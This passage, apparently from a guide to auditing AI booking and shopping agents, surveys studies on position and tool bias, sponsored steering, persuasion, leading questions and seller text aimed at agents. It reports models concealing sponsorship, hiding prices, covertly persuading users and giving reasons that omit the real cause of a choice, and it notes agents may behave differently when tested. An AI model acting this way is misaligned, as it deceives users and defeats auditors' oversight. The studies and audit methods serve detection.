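$$\delta_{\text{API}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i^{\text{API}} - \frac{1}{K}\right| \qquad \delta_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i^{\text{pos}} - \frac{1}{K}\right| \qquad \delta_{\text{model}} = \frac{\delta_{\text{API}} + \delta_{\text{pos}}}{2}$$

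$K$ is the number of tools, $P_i^{\text{API}}$ is the share of runs in which the agent chose tool $i$, and $P_i^{\text{pos}}$ is the share in which it chose the tool in position $i$. If the agent chooses one tool in 60 per cent of the runs and each of the other four in 10 per cent, the tool bias is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4. This means that 40 per cent of the choices would have to go to a different tool to make the split even.

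| Model | Tool bias | Position bias | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

These scores are higher than they look, because a model that always chose the same tool would have a tool bias of 0.8, a position bias of zero and a combined score of only 0.4. A model that always took the first tool in the list would also have a combined score of 0.4, and most of the seven models were not far from that. The combined score also does not show which kind of bias a model has. This matters to an auditor because shuffling the list would spread DeepSeek's position bias evenly across the tools but would not change Claude's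 preference for particular ones.

Most of the models favoured the same tools. If different agents all choose the same weather service, equally good rivals lose business.

The researchers had less success explaining the preferences. The best predictor was how closely a tool's description matched the wording of the request, but seven features together, including age and description length, explained less than 40 per cent of the variation. Changing the descriptions had a clearer effect. In some clusters, swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools also swapped their shares, while in others it changed almost nothing. Replacing names with random letters had smaller and less predictable effects. Scrambling the descriptions and parameters made the choices even less balanced.

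Training can also create a preference. The researchers trained a small Qwen model further on about 3.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text that repeatedly mentioned one language-detection tool. The tool's share of choices rose from 0.6 to 12.8 per cent. A choice record would show that the agent picked this tool more often, but not that training was the cause.

### A remedy for tools, but not for hotels

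Blankenstein and colleagues propose taking the final choice away from the model. A smaller model, Qwen3 14B, lists the tools that can do the job, and a program picks one of them at random. With GPT-4.1 mini, this cut the combined bias from 0.380 to 0.094, the tool bias from 0.338 to 0.108, and the position bias from 0.422 to 0.079.

In a separate test with eight tools per request, the smaller model almost never listed an unsuitable tool, but it missed about 11 per cent of the suitable ones, and 23 per cent when only two were suitable. A tool that the filter misses cannot be selected, so the filter can introduce its own bias.

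Random selection suits a choice between two equivalent search tools. It would be a bad way to choose between hotels, because it would give a suitable hotel at €175 the same chance as a better one at €145. A random choice is also harder to audit, because nobody could rerun the selection unless the provider recorded the list of suitable tools and the random number.

An uneven split between two tools that can answer the same request may not be a bias. One tool may be faster or fail less often, and the model may have learned this in training. The test measures how far the agent's choices are from an even split, not whether they harm the user, so an auditor who finds a strong preference for one search tool should compare the tools' results before criticising the agent.

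### The ACES shopping experiments

Products in a shop differ in price and quality, so even an unbiased shopping agent would not choose them all equally often. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) therefore randomised the differences. They built a mock online shop called ACES that shows eight products from real Amazon listings in two rows of four. For each of eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines, they created 500 versions of the page. Each version shuffled the products' positions and randomly changed their prices, ratings, labels and numbers of reviews. The agent saw a screenshot and chose one product for "a typical person".

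Because position and price varied independently of the products' quality, the researchers could estimate the effect of each. They used a conditional logit model, which gives every product a score $U$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}$$

The score adds up the effects of position, price, rating, reviews and labels. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to a product's score, which multiplied its odds of selection by about 3.4.

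| Effect | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred row | Top | Top | Top, but less strongly |
| Preferred columns | Middle two | First | Third and fourth |
| Price rise that a move to the top row makes up for | About 100% | About 100% | About 17% |
| Chance of selection if a product at 10% gains 0.1 in rating | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Chance of selection if a product at 10% costs a tenth more | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

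The last row follows from the price effects that Allouah and colleagues estimated. All three models preferred cheaper and better-rated products, as a sensible shopper would. But with two of them, a product could cost about twice as much in the top row as in the bottom row and still sell as often.

The models favoured different positions on the page. Claude chose a product about five times as often in the middle of the top row as in the bottom right corner, while the top left corner gave only half that increase. GPT-4.1 preferred the top left. A marketplace therefore has no single position for a hotel that every agent will favour, and an auditor can't assume that listing an option first affects every agent in the same way.

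The researchers also ran tests with one right answer. They made one product 1 per cent cheaper than otherwise identical ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to choose it in more than 63 per cent of trials, GPT-4o in more than 25 per cent. GPT-4.1, a newer model, still failed about 9 per cent of the time when the price difference was small. Taste can't explain these failures, since only the price differed. In the Lisbon booking, the prices of A and C differ by about 2 per cent, so these results are another reason to have ordinary code compare them.

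Position still mattered when the agent received a text-only list, although the preferred positions changed. Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item and Gemini the third. Telling the models to ignore position did little. When the researchers also told them to prioritise price, the models became more sensitive to price but still favoured some positions. Instead of relying on such instructions, a provider could shuffle the list before the model receives it, which would at least stop the marketplace from deciding which hotel benefits.

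The mock shop was simpler than a real one. It had no product pages, and the agent chose from a single screen. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* also used a realistic web shop and found large, predictable shifts in agents' choices when it varied prices, ratings and persuasive cues.

### Which findings hold for newer models

BiasBusters and ACES tested models from 2025 or earlier. The closest check on 2026 models is Li and colleagues' study of tool descriptions, run in August and September 2026. They balanced the order of the tools but used their own tools and requests, so the study is not an exact replication.

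Position still matters when little else separates the options. When two order-placing tools differed only in a name, all five models picked the first one in 92 to 100 per cent of trials. With three tools for reporting software problems, four of the five models picked the first in 79 to 96 per cent of trials. Tool names again had a weak effect, and descriptions again mattered. A description that explained the parameters made a model clearly more likely to pick a tool in 21 of 30 combinations of task and model, and never made it clearly less likely.

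Parameters had the least influence in BiasBusters but the most in Li and colleagues' tests. For the tools that report software problems, Li and colleagues found that models chose the version with separate fields over the version that grouped them into one object in at least 93 per cent of trials. The two studies may not conflict, because BiasBusters scrambled the text that describes each parameter, while Li and colleagues changed the parameters' names and structure.

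Position may also affect a real choice less than it affects a test of near-identical options. When Li and colleagues varied names, descriptions and parameters together, the parameters had a larger effect than position for all four models whose estimates were precise. Hotels also differ in many ways, but the position effects in ACES were large even among products that differed in price and rating.

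The amount of reasoning also seems to affect how much an option's position influences the agent's choice. Li and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could. Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models at different levels of reasoning effort and found that position mainly affected the final choice at the lower levels. A provider that saves money by reducing the agent's reasoning may make it more sensitive to the order of the list. An auditor should test the agent with the settings that customers get.

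The ACES figures for price and rating are useful as a template for a test, but not as estimates of how a 2026 agent would choose a hotel, because none of this shows that they apply to current agents.

### Testing the product that people use

Most of these experiments ran the models through an application programming interface (API), the connection that software developers use, which lets a tester set the model, the instructions and the list of options. A company's consumer app adds its own search system and hidden instructions, so it may behave differently.

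Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, compared chatbot websites with their APIs. They took 117 product questions that people had asked chatbots and sent each one three times to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, the matching APIs, and Google Search, which shows AI-generated answers called AI Overviews above its results. They sent each question to the ChatGPT or Gemini API a fraction of a second after the matching website had answered it.

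They measured overlap as the number of items two answers share, divided by the total number of different items across the two answers. If one answer recommends hotels A, C and D and another recommends C, D and E, the answers share two of four hotels, an overlap of 50 per cent.

| Overlap between answers to the same question | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Products, website asked twice | 17.8% | 28.7% |
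| Websites cited, website asked twice | 26.0% | 29.8% |
| Websites cited, API asked twice | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Websites cited, website against API | 12.0% | 14.8% |

Some of the difference between the website and the API is ordinary variation, since neither gives the same answer twice. But the sources displayed by the website and the API overlap only about half as much as those in two answers from the same website, so random variation is unlikely to explain all of the difference. This comparison doesn't cover the products recommended. The product overlaps are somewhat too low because the method counts "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

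The cause is unclear. The researchers could not confirm that ChatGPT's website and the API used the same model, because the website did not show logged-out users which model had answered. They also tested general advice without a user account, while a hotel agent may know the user's past trips and can complete a purchase. Still, testing only the API does not establish how the consumer product behaves.

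An outsider who tests only the consumer app can ask it for a hotel in Lisbon a hundred times, but she can't move a hotel down the list or change its rating, because the marketplace controls the results. She can measure what the app recommends but not easily find out why. Ideally, the provider would let her feed her own lists of hotels into the same system that serves customers. She could then send ordinary requests through the public app to check that it behaves the same way.

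EU law may make such access to ChatGPT easier. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, which requires OpenAI to undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data.

### Stated reasons and measured choices

The choice record for the Lisbon booking includes the agent's statement that C "has better reviews for almost the same price". This is true, but it may not be why the agent chose C. To check, the tester can run a paired test that lowers C's rating to 4.3, the same as A's, and changes nothing else. If the agent still picks C just as often, the better reviews were not the reason for its choice.

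She can also swap the order of A and C. Suppose the agent now picks A and explains that it is the cheapest hotel with a good rating. Both explanations describe the hotels accurately, but neither mentions the order, which was the only thing that changed.

A larger test can measure how often the agent's explanations leave out something that affected its choice. Suppose the tester runs 200 pairs of trials, swapping the order of the options within each pair, and the choice changes in 60 pairs. In another 200 pairs with nothing swapped, the choice changes in 20, so about 40 of the 60 changes are due to the order. If only three explanations mention the order, at least about 37 left it out when it had affected the choice.

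Researchers have published less evidence on shopping agents' explanations than on their choices. In BiasBusters, each model wrote a short chain of reasoning before it called a tool. Blankenstein and colleagues took a preliminary look at this reasoning and report that models often did not explain why they had picked that particular tool, but the researchers left a systematic study for later. If that pattern is general, the log will often contain no reason for the choice of search tool.

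ACES asked its agents to state their main criteria and compare the products before choosing. A product's position still influenced the choice, even when the instructions ruled it out. An auditor should therefore not take a careful comparison of prices and ratings as evidence that position had no effect.

The 2026 audit of chatbots shows that a model can recommend products confidently but inconsistently. ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference, such as "my pick", in 79 per cent of the answers that recommended something, compared with 7 per cent for Gemini. Yet two of ChatGPT's answers to the same question had less than a fifth of their products in common. The reasons it gave may still have been true, because a model could choose differently each time and explain each choice accurately. But a user who reads "my pick" would reasonably expect ChatGPT to recommend the same product an hour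 later.

Citations are no better at showing what influenced a recommendation. Through the API, ChatGPT's search returned about 37 pages per question, and the answer cited about three. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the data do not establish whether or how any of those pages contributed to the answer.

### How a test can mislead

A test can be too artificial. If the tester cuts a luxury hotel's price to €40 to measure the effect of price, the agent may avoid the hotel because the offer looks like a mistake or a fraud. She can reduce this problem by taking real requests and hotel lists from the choice records, making one small, plausible change, and stopping the agent before it pays.

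An agent could also behave differently if it recognises the test. Hotels with made-up names, identical descriptions and no reviews are obvious clues, as is a payment tool that never charges anyone. Even if the agent doesn't recognise the test, the provider could cause the same problem by treating the auditor's account better than a customer's. In either case, the agent would pass the test and still favour certain hotels in real bookings.

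One way to detect this is to run part of the experiment on real searches. The provider could shuffle the hotels in a random 5 per cent of searches before the model sees them, and record both the original and the shuffled order. In a quarter with 12,000 bookings, about 600 would come from shuffled lists. If each list has five hotels, an agent that ignores position should choose the first one about 20 per cent of the time, however good the individual hotels are. A share above about 23 per cent would be hard to explain by chance, and would give the auditor reason to doubt a laboratory test that had found no preference for the top position.

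Shuffling the order of the options should not harm users, because a sound policy makes the same choice in any order. Randomizing prices or ratings would give the agent false information about a real purchase, so the provider needs to test those features in a laboratory.

Even a good test's results can quickly go out of date when the model is updated. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference moved from the bottom row to the top when Google replaced a preview version with the official release. Blankenstein and colleagues traced unusually inconsistent results from DeepSeek to an unannounced model update between their runs, and had to repeat the DeepSeek tests.

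An agent's preferences can also change when the model stays the same. In BiasBusters, rewording the standing instructions changed which tools GPT-3.5 preferred. A test report should therefore give the model version, instructions, settings, interface and dates. The auditor should compare these with the choice records for the period she is checking. If the model version changed on 10 November, a test from October is weak evidence about bookings made after that date.

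The provider does not have to repeat the whole study after every update. It could instead run about 770 paired choices from a fixed set of requests, enough to detect a shift from 50 to 60 per cent. This test could miss a smaller shift, so the larger one is still needed from time to time. The auditor should also keep some requests secret, because a provider that knows the whole set could tune the agent to pass.

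## Detecting paid steering and manipulation by sellers

Paired tests can show that an agent favours the first hotel on a list, or a hotel with a certain phrase in its description. Such habits may be accidents of training, but anyone who knows about them can exploit them. A marketplace can sell the first position, and a seller can add the phrase to its description. The provider can also tell its model to favour a partner. An auditor therefore also needs to check whether someone with an interest in a booking changed it.

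Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as the difference that an intervention makes to the chance of a product being selected. For Hotel C and a commission deal, with the user and her request unchanged, this is:

$$\text{influence} = P(\text{C} \mid \text{deal}) - P(\text{C} \mid \text{no deal})$$

The choice records cover only bookings made while the deal existed, so the second probability has to come from a test.

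The auditor also has to find out who intervened. Qiu and Mei argue that paid advertising calls for disclosure, a platform that favours its own products calls for competition enforcement, and outsiders who plant text call for better security. The choice record can help with this, but it has gaps for every channel:

| Channel | What the choice record shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's instructions favour a partner | The chosen hotel, its commission and the rejected hotels | The instructions, unless the provider stores them |
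| A hotel pays for its place in the results | Each hotel's position | Payments to the marketplace or the tool's operator |
| The agent persuades the user | The approval screen and the agent's stated reason | The rest of the conversation |
| The agent asks a leading question | The limits derived from the user's answer | The question, and what the agent did not ask |
| A seller writes text to attract the agent | The hotel's price, rating and result | The text, unless the provider stores it |

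### Instructions that favour a partner

A provider can steer bookings with one sentence in the model's standing instructions. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants for a company that earned extra commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but did not require it. Each model could recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

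Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1, 37 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus.

In another experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that paid no commission. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 81 to 94 per cent of conversations, depending on the user's profile and the reasoning setting. When models brought up the alternative, they failed to make the sponsorship clear about 65 per cent of the time on average, and concealed prices about 21 per cent of the time. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, so an auditor who checked only whether the agent's statements were true would have found nothing wrong.

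The provider should therefore store the standing instructions, or at least their hash and version, with each choice record. But reading the instructions is not enough to rule out steering. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to act only in the customer's interest, the rate at which the models recommended the sponsored flight was often above 90 per cent.

The auditor should also test with different kinds of users. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64 per cent of users who seemed well off and 49 per cent of those who seemed poor. A test with only one user profile would miss this difference.

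To separate the user's interests from the company's, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the commission rate, then fitted this model:

$$P(\text{sponsored}) = \sigma\left(\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + \gamma\,r\,c_s\right)$$

Here $c_s$ is the price of the sponsored flight, $c_n$ the price of the other flight, $w$ the user's wealth and $r$ the commission rate. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. The parameter $\alpha$ is the model's general leaning towards the sponsored flight, while $\beta$ and $\gamma$ measure how much the model responds to the user's extra cost and to the commission.

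Most models tended to favour the sponsored flight and gave some weight to the user's cost, but the size of the commission affected their choices less consistently. An auditor could therefore compare how often an agent picks hotels that pay 5 per cent commission and hotels that pay 15 per cent, find no difference, and miss an instruction to favour both. To detect the instruction, she needs to compare the agent's choices with and without it.

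*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated these experiments on ten models with downloadable weights and two older OpenAI models. The ten recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, that rate fell to 1.0 per cent, and the rate for the two OpenAI models fell from 53 per cent to zero.

This suggests a test for outsiders who cannot read the provider's instructions. They could send the same requests with and without a demand for a table and count how often the agent chooses partner hotels. A large drop when a table is demanded would be a reason to investigate, though a table could also change an honest agent's choice by drawing attention to the price.

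Maier and colleagues also found that a badly set up AI judge could miss concealed sponsorship. One judge's input included the models' private reasoning, and it counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure. The measured concealment rate was 3 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent in the original study. A judge that checks for disclosure should therefore be given only what the user saw.

None of this shows that a particular provider gives its agent such instructions. According to Qiu and Mei's survey of company documents from May 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft separate labelled ads from the assistant's answer, Perplexity says advertisers cannot pay to appear among its related products, and Anthropic says Claude will have no ads. These are the companies' own statements, so an auditor would still have to test them.

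### Sponsored options and endorsements

A hotel can also pay the marketplace for a better place in the results. In the ACES shopping experiments, Allouah and colleagues randomly added a "Sponsored" tag to products. The tag made the models slightly less likely to choose a product, lowering a 10 per cent chance of selection to 8.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4, 8.0 per cent with GPT-4.1 and 7.9 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

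Paying for an ad could still be worthwhile, because it usually buys a better position as well as the tag. By the study's estimates for Claude, a product's chance of being chosen would rise from 10 per cent to about 25 per cent if it moved from the bottom row to the top row and gained a "Sponsored" tag, with nothing else on the page changed.

An "Overall Pick" badge from the marketplace had a much larger effect than the sponsored tag. It raised the same 10 per cent chance to 24.3 per cent with Claude, 19.9 per cent with GPT-4.1 and 42.6 per cent with Gemini. If a marketplace gave this badge to hotels that paid it more, the agent would treat payment as a sign of quality. The choice record should therefore include the badges and labels on every hotel, and the auditor should ask the marketplace how it awards them.

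Ads can also reach the agent through its tools. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) found evidence of ads on only 579 of 101,363 open servers that use the Model Context Protocol, or 0.57 per cent. This is a lower bound, since they could not examine servers that require a login. Only 9.3 per cent of the ads they collected had an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9 per cent of the ad links hid their destination.

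Such payments would not appear in the choice record's conflicts field, which comes from the provider's own list of deals. The provider may not know that a hotel has paid the operator of a search tool. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that the server mark each ad in a structured field with the advertiser, the reason for its selection and the link's destination. The application could then show this information to the user, regardless of what the model wrote. A dishonest operator could leave the field blank, but an auditor could compare the field with the links in the same result, which often contain the code that earns the operator a commission.

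### Persuading the user

An agent that needs the user's approval may try to persuade them to accept a paid option. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran two experiments with 2,012 frequent e-book readers for *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They preregistered both, publishing their predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data.

Each participant chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, using either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. The researchers chose one in five of the displayed books at random to be sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others.

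| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Moving from search to chat made little difference to people's choices, but the share who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them. The warning and labels reduced that share by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

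Participants could then keep their book or take $1. Between 30.3 and 38.7 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between the five versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had made people want the books it promoted. When participants learned which books were sponsored and could choose again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups. It fell by 1.2 points in the search group, which was not a significant change.

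The $1 choice is weak evidence that persuasion did no harm. With about 400 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 5 points. The sponsored books were also a random selection from the same catalogue, whereas a hotel that pays commission may charge more to cover it. The experiment covered one shopping session and one type of product, so its percentages may not apply to hotels.

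The chatbots often made the other books sound worse by adding warnings or describing them briefly and flatly. Both habits were more strongly associated with sponsored choices than praise was. The researchers did not vary these habits separately, so they could not establish that they caused the choices.

Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average when the chatbot was openly persuasive, and 29 words longer when it was hiding its intent. There was almost no difference when it had no instruction to persuade. An auditor can make the same comparison for hotels if the provider stores everything the agent tells users about each one. Longer descriptions of hotels that pay commission would be a warning sign, though those hotels might have more facilities to describe.

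### Questions that lead to a paid option

A provider can also influence a booking through the questions its agent asks. Suppose Hotel D pays the commission instead of C, and D is the only one of the five hotels with a pool. The agent asks the user whether she prefers a pool or a gym. She says a pool, although she cares much more about the price. The agent records a pool as one of her limits, which excludes every hotel except D.

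The selection policy now correctly returns D, which costs €12 more than C over two nights. The choice record shows that the user wanted a pool, but an auditor would also need the agent's question to see that the agent led her to that preference.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this idea with simulated shoppers who had fixed preferences. Each shopper honestly answered one question about two products. A separate model then recommended one of the products without knowing which was sponsored.

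When the questioner asked a neutral question, the model chose the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases. Telling the questioner that the platform would benefit from a sale, but that it should remain helpful, changed none of the choices. Telling the questioner to ask about the sponsored product's strength and omit its rival's raised the number to 28. The shoppers' average utility, a score of how well the product suited their preferences, fell by 0.0547 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. The targeted question left shoppers worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

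Even a full transcript may not reveal whether the assistant's question harmed the user. In Li's example, the assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. Headphones B are more comfortable than headphones A, but A are better in a respect that the question leaves out. Two shoppers truthfully answer comfort, and the assistant recommends B to both.

| Shopper | Score for A | Score for B |
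|---|---|---|
| Cares most about the feature left out | 0.760 | 0.525 |
| Cares most about comfort | 0.530 | 0.801 |

The two shoppers' transcripts are identical, even though the recommendation is right for one and wrong for the other. An auditor can still check whether the question covered the main differences between the products. An AI judge rated all 20 targeted cases in a sample as consistent with the shopper's answer, including five in which the recommendation was clearly worse than the best choice. The same judge flagged all 20 when asked whether the question covered the main differences.

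The study shows that selective questions can work, but not that companies use them. Li invented the preferences and scores, built all the products from one template and told the questioner to leave out the rival's strength. A real provider might use something closer to the milder instruction, which had no effect.

### Seller text written for the agent

Sellers can influence an agent without the provider's knowledge. In ACES, Allouah and colleagues let a second model rewrite one product's description, with instructions not to invent features. They compared 200 trials before the change with 200 after it. On average, the product's share of choices rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but a quarter produced significant gains of up to 23.6 points.

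*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that adding made-up text cues to a worse option could make models pass over the best one.

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) measured how praise in tool descriptions affected two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, as they chose between pairs of tools. Adding four kinds of praise, without any checkable claim, raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points. Even when a tool's numerical limit was too small for the task, praise raised the share of trials in which nano picked it from 16 to 51 per cent. Neither model picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language, with or without praise.

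Other attacks use text that poses as instructions to the agent or makes false claims about a tool. Wang tested several defences against promotional text, which may not work as well against those attacks:

| Defence | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| A "Sponsored" label | Reduced choices of the promoted tool by 26 to 34 points in four of five models, with no clear effect in the fifth |
| A warning in the standing instructions | Reduced them by 12 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no clear effect in the other four |
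| Listing limits in separate fields and removing sales text | Raised nano's correct choices from 49 to 88 per cent, and mini's by 11 points |

The results for labels and warnings come from an exploratory study, and the results for separate fields come from only two small models. Still, these results support giving the model a hotel's price, rating and refund date as separate fields and leaving out the hotel's slogans. Ranking the hotels with ordinary code instead of the model would keep praise from affecting the ranking itself, but a misleading sentence could still make the model misread a refund date.

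To test for seller manipulation, the auditor can replace a hotel's description with a neutral one that contains the same facts. If the agent then chooses the hotel much less often, the original wording was influencing it. If the provider saved the listing texts, she can pick which hotels to test by looking for those whose share of bookings jumped after their descriptions changed.

### An extra €15,000 on 12,000 bookings

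An auditor can also look for signs of steering in what users paid. For each booking, she uses the ranking program to find the policy's best option, then subtracts that hotel's price from the price the user paid to get the excess cost. Suppose the marketplaces have supplied the search results missing from the provider's log, so she can do this for all 12,000 bookings in the quarter.

| Bookings | Number | Average excess cost | Total |
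|---|---|---|---|
| Booked hotel pays commission | 3,000 | €6 | €18,000 |
| Booked hotel pays no commission | 9,000 | €1 | €9,000 |

If the bookings with a commission had also averaged €1 in excess cost, their total would have been €3,000 instead of €18,000. The difference of €15,000 is a good reason to investigate, because users paid more above the policy's best option when the provider had something to gain.

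It does not prove steering, because an agent that ignored commissions could produce the same averages. Users sometimes turn down the policy's choice or ask for something special, and rooms sell out. Suppose this happens in a tenth of all bookings, and the hotels that pay commission are generally more expensive:

| | Agent that ignores commissions | Agent that steers |
|---|---|---|
| Departures from the policy's choice, commission paid | 300 of 3,000, at €60 extra each | 900 of 3,000, at €20 extra each |
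| Departures from the policy's choice, no commission | 900 of 9,000, at €10 extra each | 900 of 9,000, at €10 extra each |
| Average excess cost | €6 and €1 | €6 and €1 |

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95 per cent interval for the €5 difference is about €4.35 to €5.65, calculated from the figures for the agent that ignores commissions. But the auditor could not use a larger sample to determine whether commissions caused the gap.

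She can learn more by counting the departures as well as averaging their cost. In this example, the steering agent departs from the policy's choice three times as often when it books a hotel that pays commission. This difference could still have an innocent explanation, such as many users asking for a chain where they collect loyalty points, so she should compare bookings in the same city and price range and check the reasons recorded for each departure.

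A paired test that changes only the commission would show whether it affects the agent's choices. The auditor takes a representative set of requests and hotel lists from the choice records and runs the provider's full system on each list twice, once with Hotel C paying commission and once with Hotel A paying it. The prices, ratings, descriptions and order stay the same. If the agent chooses each hotel more often when that hotel pays commission, the commission is affecting the choice. To detect a rise from 25 to 30 per cent in how often the agent chooses a hotel, the auditor needs about 1,250 runs of each version.

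She has to change the commission everywhere the system uses it. If the standing instructions name partner hotels, she has to change those names as well as the list of deals, or the steering would remain. If the model learned in training to favour certain hotels, she would have to swap the hotels' names in a separate test.

An excess cost of zero does not rule out steering either. The calculation covers only hotels in the candidate set, so it would miss the extra €30 the user paid when Hotel F was not in the set. It would also miss a leading question that changed her limits, because the policy's best option would change with them.

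### How well disclosure works

Auditors can check disclosures, but the evidence that disclosure protects users is weak. In the book experiment, more than half of the participants chose a sponsored book despite a warning and clear labels. The experiment didn't test the EU's proposed conflict rule, which would require users to confirm separately that they accept the sponsorship. But the results suggest that a confirmation may come too late if the agent has already talked the user out of the alternatives.

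Labels may have more effect on agents than on people. Wang's "Sponsored" label substantially reduced the effect of sales text in four of five models, although the tag in ACES had only a small effect. But most of the ads that Pouryousef and colleagues found had no label for an agent to respond to.

Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that a conversational agent should owe its user a fiduciary duty. The company behind it would then have to disclose a conflict of interest, eliminate it or have the agent refuse to help. The paper offers no experimental evidence on which works best. The results from Salvi and colleagues favour eliminating the conflict where possible, because the label did not stop the chatbot from promoting sponsored books and playing down the others.

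Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial goals. For the Lisbon booking, the provider could keep commission data away from the model and the ranking code, and check for a commission only after the agent has chosen a hotel. Ordinary code, not the model, should write the disclosure, because the models Wu and colleagues tested often failed to make sponsorship clear. If the approval screen also shows a hotel that pays no commission, the same code should describe both hotels in the same format so that the alternative does not sound worse.
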